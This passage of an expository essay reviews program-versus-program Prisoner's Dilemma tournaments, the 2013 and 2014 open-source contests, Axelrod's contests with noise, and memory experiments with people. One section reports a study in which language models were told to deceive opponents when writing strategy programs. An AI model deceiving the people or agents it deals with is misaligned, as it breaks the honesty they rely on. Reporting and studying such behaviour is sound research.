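| oaz | 26 | 26.10 |
| Sean Nolan | 28 | 26.06 |
| LEmma | 25 | 25.14 |
| skepsci | 24 | 24.94 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | 20 | 24.24 |

Luck had a large effect on the official ranking. Three entries, CooperateBot and those of oaz and Sean Nolan, always cooperated, so they should have done equally well. They scored 24, 26 and 28 in the official run because 12, 13 and 14 of their opponents happened to cooperate. Over 100 runs, their averages differed by only 0.06. The two coin-tossing programs came second and third in the official run, but seventh and sixth over the 100 runs, with averages of about 32.

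If a program tosses a coin in each of 20 games against fixed opponents, its own tosses alone give its score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Opponents that also act at random add more variation, because each of their moves is worth two points. Sy's official lead of one point was therefore very weak evidence of a better program. Averaging over 100 runs cuts such errors to a tenth, so Quinn's two-point lead over Sy in the re-run is unlikely to be luck.

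*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), which studies a game between strategies written in ordinary prose, cites the 2013 contest as evidence that analysing programs is fragile, because the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. They did so in the official run, but four of the top five programs in the re-run examined their opponents. The contest is better evidence that examining opponents was difficult than that it was useless.

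### What the leading programs did

Quinn's program cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate. It waited nine seconds and then defected against all other programs. Quinn hoped that cooperating with those three would fool opponents that tested how a program treated simple cooperators. The example entry in the rules ran such a test, and cooperated with any program that would cooperate with one particular cooperator.

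In the official run, selbram's program never cooperated, although its author had designed it as a conditional cooperator. It ran its opponent and copied the result, but only if the opponent also passed a check meant to exclude cooperators, random programs and others that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents. Its author had expected many more programs like it, and many more games of mutual cooperation.

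The two programs that did best on average mostly defected, as causal decision theory recommends against strangers. Defecting worked because many opponents were easy to exploit. A participant checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a particular program that always defects. One of the two exceptions was Sy's, which moved at random.

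Entrants had guessed wrongly what others would submit. One entrant who submitted a simple cooperator had first simulated the contest with strategies that people had discussed online. The cooperator did well there because many of those strategies rewarded programs for cooperating with simple cooperators. This entrant also didn't know Scheme well enough to write the more complex strategies. Some of the entrants who did write complex programs concentrated on outwitting other complex programs, but there were few of those in the contest.

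Other entrants tried to influence what their rivals submitted. One announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with a simple cooperator, then submitted one that defected against exactly those opponents. The announcement could mislead people who were still writing their programs, but not a program that read the submitted code.

### Time, mistakes, randomness and rank

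LaVictoire's rules do not penalise computing time, but in the 2013 contest a program that ran its opponent used up part of its own ten seconds. Quinn exploited this by submitting a program that waited nine seconds. Quinn expected any program that ran the entry twice to find that it defects and to defect in return. Quinn would then get one point whether or not the opponent finished, but an opponent that ran out of time would get nothing instead of one point.

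HonoreDB's program ran out of time against Quinn's. But it had cooperated with selbram's program, which defected against everyone, so it might have cooperated with Quinn's too if it had been able to answer. If so, Quinn scored two points fewer because of the delay. Several other entries used a timer to protect themselves, defecting against any opponent that took too long to simulate. Such a program can't distinguish a slow cooperator from a defector, so running out of time can lead to the same wrong move as misreading the code.

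Programming mistakes also affected some scores, which are therefore weak evidence about the rules that the entrants wanted to test. nshepperd's entry was a variation on PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proofs. It replaced Scheme's command for running code with its own version, which didn't make the standard functions available by default, so the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used this command. HonoreDB removed parts of another entry shortly before submitting it because they didn't work on every system. Another entrant wrote a simple program, noticed that it defected against itself and cooperated with a program that always defects, and left it unchanged.

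After the contest, nshepperd realised that running an opponent's code might have been dangerous as well as slow. In AlexMennen's set-up, a program could perhaps have changed the meaning of a basic command such as "if" for any program that simulated it, and so forced that program to cooperate. LaVictoire's tournament doesn't have this risk, because code there can't change a program that reads or runs it.

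LaVictoire had allowed random moves, but they defeated a common way of predicting opponents, which was to run their code. Suppose a program runs a coin-tosser once and copies the result. It cooperates half the time, whatever the coin-tosser does in the real game, and the coin-tosser averages 1.5 points. A program that always defected would get only 1 against the same opponent. Four entries played randomly. The call for a random number was usually visible in the source code, though one entry, by itaibn, disguised what it was doing. One entrant said that a test for such calls would have been worth adding if so many random programs had been likely.

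The highest score earned a prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. This gave entrants a reason to hold others back, which LaVictoire had avoided by supposing that there were enough prizes for everyone. One participant had pointed out the problem before the contest. If four programs play and A and B cooperate with each other, while every other game ends in mutual defection, A and B share first place with 4 points each. If instead every pair cooperates except A and D, A scores 5, but B and C score 6. A's entrant would prefer the second outcome if they wanted points, but the first if they wanted the prize.

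AlexMennen designed the payoffs so that making an opponent time out would never be worthwhile. A timeout doesn't raise a defector's score, since the defector gets 1 point whether the other program defects or fails to answer. But it slightly helps the defector's rank, because a rival loses a point. When a reader pointed this out, AlexMennen expected the effect to be small. Quinn deliberately used a delay to try to exploit it.

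### Why no entry relied on proofs

Some participants already knew the ideas behind FairBot and PrudentBot, and one asked whether they could work in the contest. Another replied that each program would need to contain a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and about the opponent's prover. Theoretical results on bounded search suggest that ten seconds is far too short for that. The quick method for calculating what modal agents do didn't help either, because it works from their logical formulas and the contest's opponents were ordinary Scheme programs.

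A working prover would also have needed opponents whose behaviour it could prove. It could easily have proved that the three simple cooperators would cooperate, but it would probably have found no proof for most of the others, and a FairBot defects when it finds none. Unless other entrants had written programs that were easy to analyse, it would have behaved much like a program that always defects.

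One would-be entrant tried to write a program that would analyse its opponent's code without full proofs. It would estimate the probability p that the opponent's move depended on its own, and cooperate if p was at least 1/2, because cooperating gives up one point and gains two with probability p. One difficulty was that a variable's value could change partway through the opponent's code, so the analysis had to track every variable on every possible path. The entrant never finished the program and later decided that the rule didn't make sense in general.

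Most of the serious entries ran their opponents instead. In the discussion before the deadline, a participant posted essentially the same program that Oesterheld published six years later as ε-grounded Fair Bot.

### The 2014 contest

A second contest in 2014 removed some of these problems. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, it gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents. The organiser, who posts as tetronian2, didn't let programs read their opponents' code. Entrants wrote in Haskell, which made it easy to restrict what a program could do, and anyone who didn't know Haskell could send the organiser a description to translate.

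Eleven programs took part, and each pair played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs had up to five seconds for each move and could remember earlier rounds of the match. In each round, both programs scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its opponent scored 0. After every pair had played, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again, until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

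CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place, each winning or tying for first in 968 tournaments. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third with 963, all of them three-way ties in which the leading programs cooperated with each other in every round. All three used similar rules that tried to find out whether an opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if so, and otherwise exploited it.

TatForTit came fourth and won the other 32 tournaments by defecting near the end. Against CheeseBot in the final stages, it defected in round 98 and both then defected until the end, for a score of 298 to 293. Full cooperation would have given them 300 each, so TatForTit gave up two points to make its rival lose seven, which was again worthwhile because the programs were ranked.

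These programs had memories, so the threat of retaliation in later rounds gave them a reason to cooperate. But everyone knew that round 100 was the last, so the argument that rules out cooperation from the last round backwards should have applied. CheeseBot's author explained afterwards that simulation can block this argument by letting a program punish a late defection before it happens. Such a program defects in every round after anyone has defected. In round 98, it also simulates the last two rounds and defects immediately if its opponent is going to defect in either. An opponent that plans to defect at the end would gain two points by doing so but lose more than that in the rounds before.

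In the repeated matches, one unexplained move could also ruin a program's chances. In one tournament, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot suddenly defected against an opponent in round 43, perhaps because a simulation took longer than usual. The opponent retaliated, and both defected for the rest of the match. This eliminated a program that nearly always reached the final.

Before the contest, one entrant objected that it no longer tested programs that know each other's code, because simulation reveals much less. For example, a program can't recognise members of its own clique by running them if it sees only their moves. The organiser agreed and said the restriction was deliberate. Another reader asked how to tell a pure cooperator from a program that defects once in ten million moves. Even a million simulations would usually show no difference, but anyone reading the code would see the exception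 immediately. The two contests therefore tested different kinds of access, and memory and safer simulation may also have helped make the second more orderly.

### Programs written by language models

Difficulty with programming limited the 2013 contest, but this may be less of an obstacle now that large language models can write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well such models read strategic programs and then let a model write them.

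The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate in every one of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The right answers came from running the programs. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when comments and class names were removed, and 84.2 percent when every other name was also replaced with meaningless text. Models did worse on programs that used random numbers, which had also caused trouble in 2013.

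The best model's accuracy exceeds the two-thirds that conditional cooperators needed in the earlier worked example, but the comparison is rough. The test covers only one very simple opponent, and the overall score doesn't distinguish trusting a defector from the less harmful mistake of rejecting a cooperator.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play on their behalf. Each program could read its opponent's code before playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models then saw the results and their opponents' code and wrote new programs, repeating this process for ten stages. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move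 around a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

Traces of the running programs showed that they used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many came to resemble tit for tat. But while the programs adapted less during play, the models continued to respond to their opponents when rewriting the programs between stages. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9 percent of the strategies after the first stage had no link to the opponent's previous program.

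The models told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, models that simply maximised their score took over. Whether cooperation prevailed therefore depended on both the game and the starting population.

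The experiment is better controlled than the 2013 contest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading code. The programs in this experiment remembered earlier rounds, so they could play tit for tat without reading their opponents' code. The models' training data probably also included discussions of these strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied only two-player games with fully visible code.

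Lin, Zhu and colleagues address the problem of faulty programs more directly in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Their language model reads an opponent's code and repeatedly rewrites its own program in response, using the score and tests of whether the program runs correctly. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative task on a grid. The players' interests mostly align in such games, so these results are weaker evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

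### What contests and proofs can each establish

A proof can cover opponents that nobody has written yet. FairBot's proof shows that no program can exploit it, which no number of contest games could establish. Quinn's average of 37.08 came from games against one set of opponents. Against 20 ideal FairBots, the same program would get 20 points, while another FairBot would get 40.

A proof can also remove doubts about luck and faulty code. For every match they report between their eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues used Lean either to check the result or to prove exactly how it depends on an open question about proof lengths. In 2013, by contrast, a participant had to ask whether anyone had checked that the entries carried out their intended strategies.

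Duclaux and colleagues chose their eight programs, so a theorem about those programs doesn't show what other people would submit. The 2013 contest gives some evidence. Three of the 21 entries always cooperated, which makes exploiting such programs, as PrudentBot does, look more useful than it might have in theory. nshepperd had removed a similar feature for fear that other programs would punish it, and regretted this when the results came out. The contest also revealed problems that the theorems had left out, such as the time a hostile opponent can waste.

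One participant in 2013 suggested combining the two methods. Each entrant would submit machine-checkable proofs of claims about their program, and the organiser would verify the proofs and pass them to the program's opponents. A program could then rely on a claim without finding the proof itself. The right claim is hard to state, because "I cooperate with anyone who provably cooperates with me" refers to other programs making similar claims. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification and leave open whether programs written by language models could meet that standard.

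## Repeated-game tournaments with and without errors

Programs in Robert Axelrod's contests around 1980 could remember an opponent's moves but couldn't read its code, the reverse of LaVictoire's setup. No program misread a move or made one by accident. Axelrod famously concluded from these games that a simple rule of reciprocity does best. Other researchers have since rerun the games with errors, so this is the best-studied case of a conclusion reached under an idealisation and then tested without it.

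The contests can't distinguish between the decision theories, because programs could retaliate. The winning rule, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. According to *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000), no rule does better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself if another round is likely enough to follow. With Axelrod's payoffs, the probability of another round has to exceed 2/3. The contests can show how much a result depends on the absence of errors and on the choice of opponents.

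### The two contests

The payoffs were the same as in the 2014 contest. Programs scored 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one program defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Game theorists from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics sent 14 programs to the first contest. Every program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. A match lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each.

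The simplest program, tit for tat, won. It came from Anatol Rapoport, whose argument about rational players had given Howard the idea for his imaginary tournament. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second contest, which drew 62 programs from six countries, some from readers of computer hobbyist magazines. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

Axelrod hid the length of the matches in his second contest so that no program could plan to defect in the last round. The rules said that each move had a 0.346 percent chance of ending the game, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. His report lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out from the reported average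 of 151 that the fifth must have been 156.

Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it either ties or finishes up to 5 points behind. It won the contests because it achieved mutual cooperation with many opponents, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated at once, it forgave just as quickly, it didn't aim to outscore its opponent, and it was easy to understand.

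Grim trigger, the automaton that answers one defection by defecting for ever, has all of these properties except forgiveness. It came seventh of 14 in the first contest and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worst of the 39 programs that never defected first. Some opponents defected occasionally to test the response. Tit for tat defected once in return and went back to cooperating, but grim trigger defected for the rest of the match, and these opponents soon stopped cooperating too.

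### How one slip spreads

Tit for tat's quick retaliation becomes a problem when two copies of it play each other and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move with some small probability, independently of the other. Write C for cooperate and D for defect, with the first player's move first. The last round then determines the next one as follows:

| Last round | No slip | First player slips | Second player slips | Both slip |
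|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | DC | CD | DD |
| CD | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| DC | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| DD | DD | CD | DC | CC |

When two players each copy the other's last move, a single mistake ends mutual cooperation, and they then take turns defecting. The next mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation, and either pattern lasts until one of them makes another mistake.

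Each of the four outcomes appears exactly once in every column. If all four are equally likely in one round, they are therefore equally likely in the next. Slips can also take the players from any outcome to any other, so they approach this even split wherever they start. In the long run, each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

points a round instead of 3. Two players who tossed coins would do just as well.

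The probability of a slip doesn't affect this result, only how long the players take to reach it. If each slips once in 100 moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the players average about 2.52 over a match of 151 rounds. If they slip less often, cooperation lasts longer but eventually decays to the same level.

Rare errors do far less damage in one-shot games between programs that read code than in repeated games. With the payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 70, two conditional cooperators that wrongly reject each other one time in 100 average 49.8, because each mistake affects only one game. Two tit-for-tat players with the same payoffs and error rate would eventually average 40, because they remember the previous round and a mistake in one round leads to retaliation in the next.

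Errors of perception and implementation have the same effect on tit for tat. A player that mistakes cooperation for defection will defect in the next round, as will one that sees the cooperation correctly but makes the wrong move. Such a perception error is possible only if the player doesn't see its own score, because with these payoffs a player that cooperates scores 3 only when its opponent cooperates too.

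### Three ways to recover

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit for tat cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability g. The best value of g is the largest one that doesn't make defecting profitable. A player who defects once against a cooperating opponent gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the opponent retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the player 3 points if it has gone back to cooperating. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as

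2 ≤ 3(1 − g),

so g can be at most 1/3. A player who defects in every round averages 1 + 4g, which stays below 3 for any g under 1/2, so the first limit is the one that matters.

Two generous players average about 2.97 when g is 1/3 and one move in 100 is a slip. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who simulated populations in which successful rules spread and players made random errors. Generous tit for tat prevailed, rather than the original.

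Generous tit for tat is easier to exploit than the original, because it also forgives opponents who defect on purpose. A program that always defects averages 2.33 against it, compared with little more than 1 against the original tit for tat. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, finds more broadly that the rules that do best with their own kind under noise generally forgive as much as possible, which also makes them easier to exploit.

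A second repair is contrition. A contrite player keeps track of who is at fault, and if it has defected without provocation, it accepts the punishment without retaliating. Suppose Ann and Bob are both contrite, and Ann defects by accident. In the next round Bob defects, as he is entitled to, while Ann cooperates. After that, both cooperate.

Contrite tit for tat doesn't work if the players disagree about what happened. Suppose Ann cooperates but Bob sees a defection. Bob punishes her in the next round, and because she cooperates in that round, he considers the matter settled. Ann has seen an unprovoked defection, so she punishes Bob in the round after. Bob sees this as a second offence and punishes her again. Each believes the other is at fault, and they take turns defecting, as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016)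 therefore treats a player's standing as public information that contrite tit for tat needs in addition to the record of moves.

The third repair is a different rule, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3, and changes it if that earned 1 or 0. If Ann defects by accident, she gets 5 and Bob gets 0, so she defects again and Bob switches to defecting. Both now get 1, so both switch, and they are cooperating again two rounds after the slip.

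Pavlov does badly against a program that always defects. It alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, so it averages 0.5 per round. The defector averages 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating, so Pavlov doesn't deter defection with Axelrod's payoffs.

The table compares what happens under each rule when two players who both follow it have been cooperating and a single error occurs. Each loss is the total for both players, calculated from the rules above.

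| Rule | Cost of an accidental defection | Cost of mistaking cooperation for defection | Average against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 a round until the next error | 1 a round until the next error | 1 |
| Generous (g = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2 on average | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2 | 1 a round until the next error | 1 |
| Pavlov | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Contrition corrects slips with the smallest loss of payoff and doesn't let defectors exploit it, but it doesn't correct misperceptions. Generosity and Pavlov handle both kinds of error because neither requires the players to agree on who defected first.

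Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulated populations and theory to compare generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and Pavlov. They studied errors in carrying out a choice, which are the kind that contrition can handle. Generous tit for tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat did even better when they had. Pavlov was not robust in either case.

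The difference between the first two results makes sense because a contrite player can stop a feud that its own slip began, but not one that began with a slip by an ordinary tit-for-tat player. When the contrite player punishes that slip, tit for tat answers with another defection, which the contrite player treats as a new offence. To end such a feud, the contrite player needs a partner that also accepts punishment for its own slips. A generous player eventually ends the feud whoever started it.

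### Running the second contest again

The code for the first contest is lost, but the programs for all 63 players in the second survive, written in the old programming language Fortran. Knight and colleagues got them running on modern computers with as few changes as possible and repeated the contest 25,000 times, whereas Axelrod had run it once.

Tit for tat again had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round, and won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original contest, averaged 2.861 and won 31 percent, so it might have won in 1980 with different random numbers. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, mostly by one to three places, and the program that had come last came last again.

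Danny Champion's program had the largest change in rank near the top, falling from second place to twelfth. It cooperated for ten moves and played tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defected only if the opponent had just defected, the opponent's cooperation rate was below 60 percent, and a random number exceeded that cooperation rate. The program calculated the rate by counting the opponent's cooperative moves, but Champion had forgotten to reset the count at the start of a match. Knight and colleagues corrected this before running the program.

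The mistake could have made Champion judge an opponent partly by a previous opponent's moves. In *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, Axelrod (1993) tells users of a later version of the software to compile it so that each program's variables keep their values from one move to the next. The programs need this to remember a match, but it could also carry Champion's count into the next one. A new opponent would then look more cooperative than it was, and Champion would retaliate too rarely. Nobody knows whether this happened in 1980, since Axelrod may have run every match separately.

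### How much depended on the opponents

The second contest favoured tit for tat. Programs cooperated on 75 percent of their moves on average, and the best ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first contest, and many of them had written programs that resembled it or were meant to cooperate with it. The ranking also depended largely on a few opponents. Axelrod had found that a program's scores against five of the others accounted for 98 percent of the variation in overall scores, and the figure in the reproduction was 96 percent.

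To see what a few more entries would have changed, Knight and colleagues took 209 newer strategies from an open-source library and added them in every combination of up to four. This made nearly 79 million tournaments.

| New entrants | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

Tit for tat won 177 (85 percent) of the 209 tournaments with one newcomer, and no newcomer won any. Knight and colleagues describe this as an increase on the 63 percent in the original field, but the two figures measure different things. The 63 percent is the share of single runs that tit for tat won, and in single runs another program often came first by luck. Each tournament with a newcomer seems to have one winner, based on scores averaged over many repetitions. By that measure tit for tat would have won the original field,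 so adding a newcomer probably made its position slightly worse.

But tit for tat fell to fourth place when Knight and colleagues added every entry from a small 2012 contest. Two generous rules came first and third, and Borufsen's program came second. Generosity was therefore useful even in games without errors.

Borufsen's program came sixteenth in a field of 272 that combined the library and the old programs, the highest place of any old entry. Computers had trained eleven of the fifteen programs above it. Knight (2025), writing about these results on his website, concludes that the second contest suited tit for tat unusually well and that it is a mistake to generalise from it. The tournaments with newcomers support him, since tit for tat was hard to dislodge while the original entries made up most of the field and much easier to dislodge once they didn't.

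Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, had already reached a similar conclusion using data from the first contest and some newer data. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted the winner.) They found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success. For example, tit for tat would have finished near the bottom if the organiser had counted matches won instead of points.

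### What errors changed

Knight and colleagues also reran the second contest with a 1 percent chance that each move would be switched to its opposite. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent. The ranking changed a great deal, and several programs moved from the middle to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

Borufsen's program had ways to escape from mutual defection and from the pattern in which two players take turns defecting. It also checked every 25 moves whether the opponent seemed random or hostile, and if so it stopped cooperating. Errors often cause two programs of the tit-for-tat type to start taking turns defecting. This never happens in a contest without errors, so the escape methods were of little use there.

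Other old programs also did better with errors. In the field of 272, the best of the original entries came sixteenth without errors, fifth with 1 percent errors and third with 5 percent. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these programs were too elaborate for the peaceful conditions of 1980. They add that the comparison isn't entirely fair to the other entrants, many of whom would have added a way to handle errors if the rules had mentioned them.

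There is good evidence that tit for tat copes badly with errors, but the best replacement seems to depend on the opponents. In the noisy rerun, programs that cooperated somewhat less than their partners tended to do better. The winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, compared with 70 percent for tit for tat. But in a 1991 contest with noise and 13 entries, the successful programs were generous ones that cooperated more than their partners did. Tit for tat did poorly in both contests.

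These reruns tested implementation errors, in which the move itself changes and both players see the changed move correctly. If players remembered the same match differently, the ranking might change, especially for rules such as contrition.

### Trained programs and complete fields

The trained programs come from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). Harper and colleagues started from general designs with adjustable settings and used an algorithm to search for the settings that scored best against a large collection of known strategies. One design is a table with a response for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the program's own last two moves.

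They then held a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds to a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The trained programs took the first eleven places, and the table of responses came first with 2.955 points a round. Tit for tat didn't win once. The most successful programs still never defected first, but they were quick to retaliate and exploited weaker opponents. The program that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches but didn't make the top fifteen on points.

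When each move had a 5 percent chance of coming out wrong, DBS, a program designed by people, won. Au and Nau (2006) built it to judge whether an unexpected move was an accident or a real change in the opponent's behaviour (*Is it Accidental or Intentional*). Two programs trained with noise came next. But the trained programs had practised against many of the opponents they later met, so their results show how well a program can adapt to known opponents and are weaker evidence about how it would do against unfamiliar ones.

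A tournament organiser can avoid choosing the opponents by entering every program of a certain size. In *Games between Programs* (2026), Stephen Wolfram writes that he had always been suspicious of Axelrod's result because it depended on which programs people happened to submit. He had all 22 distinct machines with two internal states play one another. Grim trigger came first, and tit for tat was far down the list. The ranking depended on the length of the match. Grim trigger took the lead only after 13 rounds, and among the 956 machines with three states the final order took more than 500 rounds to emerge.

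Grim trigger did so much better than in Axelrod's contests because many small machines hardly respond to their opponents. For example, one machine alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent does. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat copies it one round late and averages 2.5 points a round against it, while grim trigger soon defects in every round and averages 3. Axelrod had made the same point in 2000 about an earlier simulation with two-state machines, which he thought provided the kind of opponents that grim trigger exploits well.

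Entering every small program keeps the organiser's taste out of the selection, but it gives programs that nobody would write as much weight as sensible ones. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) had dealt with this problem in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, some years before Wolfram's study. They entered all 32 rules that depend only on each player's last move, and the rule that always defects won the plain tournament. They then let each rule's share of the population grow or shrink with its score. The rule that always defects lost its source of points as the rules it exploited died out, and grim trigger, tit for tat and Pavlov all did well.

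Neither of these studies included errors, which would greatly lower grim trigger's score. If two grim triggers each make an error once in 100 moves, they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then defect for ever, except for occasional errors. Their long-run average score is about 1.03 per round, less than half of what two tit-for-tat players get. A result can therefore depend on the assumption of error-free play even when the list of opponents is complete.

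### Whether such games explain anything

Some critics doubt that any version of the game explains much about real cooperation. In *Prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue that it has largely failed to explain anything of interest to social scientists or biologists, despite almost 16,000 articles about it since 1960, by their count. Their main example is Axelrod's best-known application of the game, to the informal truces between opposing soldiers in First World War trenches. They argue that he and others greatly overstated the success of this application, and that the same is probably true of other cases.

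Axelrod had described the purpose of such models differently fifteen years earlier. He thought proofs and simulations in game theory were mainly meant to clarify basic principles that may appear in many settings, not to represent any one setting accurately. He kept the models simple so that people could understand everything that produced a surprising result. He also thought later research had found cooperation based on reciprocity among individuals, nations and even animals.

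This is a reasonable defence of the tournaments. The calculation of 2.25 shows why exact retaliation is a bad idea for players who make mistakes, without describing any actual war or market. The defence is weaker for the claim about the trenches. Explaining those truces would require evidence that the soldiers faced roughly these payoffs and kept the peace for the reasons in the model, which simulated matches cannot provide.

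## Experiments with people who misperceive and forget

Simulated players follow the rule their programmer gives them and make errors at whatever rate the programmer sets. Experiments can measure which rules people follow and how often they make errors. They show that people forget more than rules such as tit for tat allow, but are more patient with apparent defections when they know that errors happen.

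### Playing with a loaded memory

Tit for tat requires a player to remember only the partner's last move, but other mental tasks compete for even that much memory. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and half of them also had to look for matching pairs of cards between rounds. According to *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011), players without the extra task seemed to use a rule based on the last two rounds, while players with it used a simpler rule, similar to tit for tat, based on only the last round.

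A rule is hard to infer from a list of moves, though. In a 1996 paper, Wedekind and Milinski noted that people rarely cooperated after a round in which they had defected and their partner had cooperated, and took this as evidence for Pavlov, which repeats a move that has just earned a high payoff. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, point out that grim trigger would produce the same behaviour. After mutual defection, however, Pavlov cooperates and grim trigger doesn't. The people in the 1996 experiment rarely cooperated then either, which suggests something closer to grim trigger.

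Later experiments looked at which part of memory matters. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports that people used strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating what they held in memory, but not when they only had to hold on to it. This makes sense because players have to update their memory of the partner's last move every round.

The evidence on whether a second task makes people less cooperative is mixed. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had some players classify tones throughout the game. These players cooperated less than the others and punished less on moral grounds. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) found no such effect in a version where one player moves before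 the other. The games differed in several ways, including the option to punish, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Experimenters can also limit memory directly by controlling how many past rounds players can see. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that cooperation was much higher with the smallest amount of memory than with none, and highest when players could see two rounds. Unlike LaVictoire's programs, people therefore seem to need some record of the past to cooperate.

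### How often people forget

Stevens and colleagues tested whether people were able to follow a rule like tit for tat. Their 216 participants saw the names and photographs of several simulated partners, each with the words "cooperates" or "does not cooperate". In each later round, they had to say what each partner had done last time before seeing that partner's new move. They earned 5 cents for every correct answer. The computer chose the moves at random, so there was no pattern to learn.

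Participants were wrong 9.5 percent of the time with 5 partners, 22.5 percent with 10 and 24 percent with 15. Guesses are wrong half the time, so the last two figures are what one would expect if participants knew the answer in about half the trials and guessed in the rest. The number of earlier rounds with a partner made no difference, but seeing other partners in between increased errors. The error rate was below 10 percent with no other partners in between and about twice as high after just one.

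Participants remembered cooperation and defection equally well, which counts against the idea that people have a special memory for cheats. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* also counts against it, having found that people remember whichever kind of partner is less common. If so, they remember defectors best when defectors are rare.

Stevens and colleagues then put these error rates into a simulation with Axelrod's payoffs. The population began with 11 players for each of nine rules, including tit for tat, its generous and contrite variants, grim trigger, Pavlov and constant defection. Each player met 10 partners for 10 rounds. A player that misremembered mistook its partner's last cooperation for defection, or the reverse. The more successful rules gained more copies in the next generation, until only one rule was left.

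| Error rates taken from | Runs won by constant defection | Runs won by grim trigger | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with 10 or 15 partners | 83% | 17% | 6.2% |
| People with 5 partners | 74.5% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

In the earlier example of one-shot games, conditional cooperators needed to classify each other correctly only two-thirds of the time. People with 15 partners remembered 76 percent of moves correctly, yet cooperation collapsed in the simulation. The comparison is rough because the games differ, and in repeated games each mistake can also set off retaliation.

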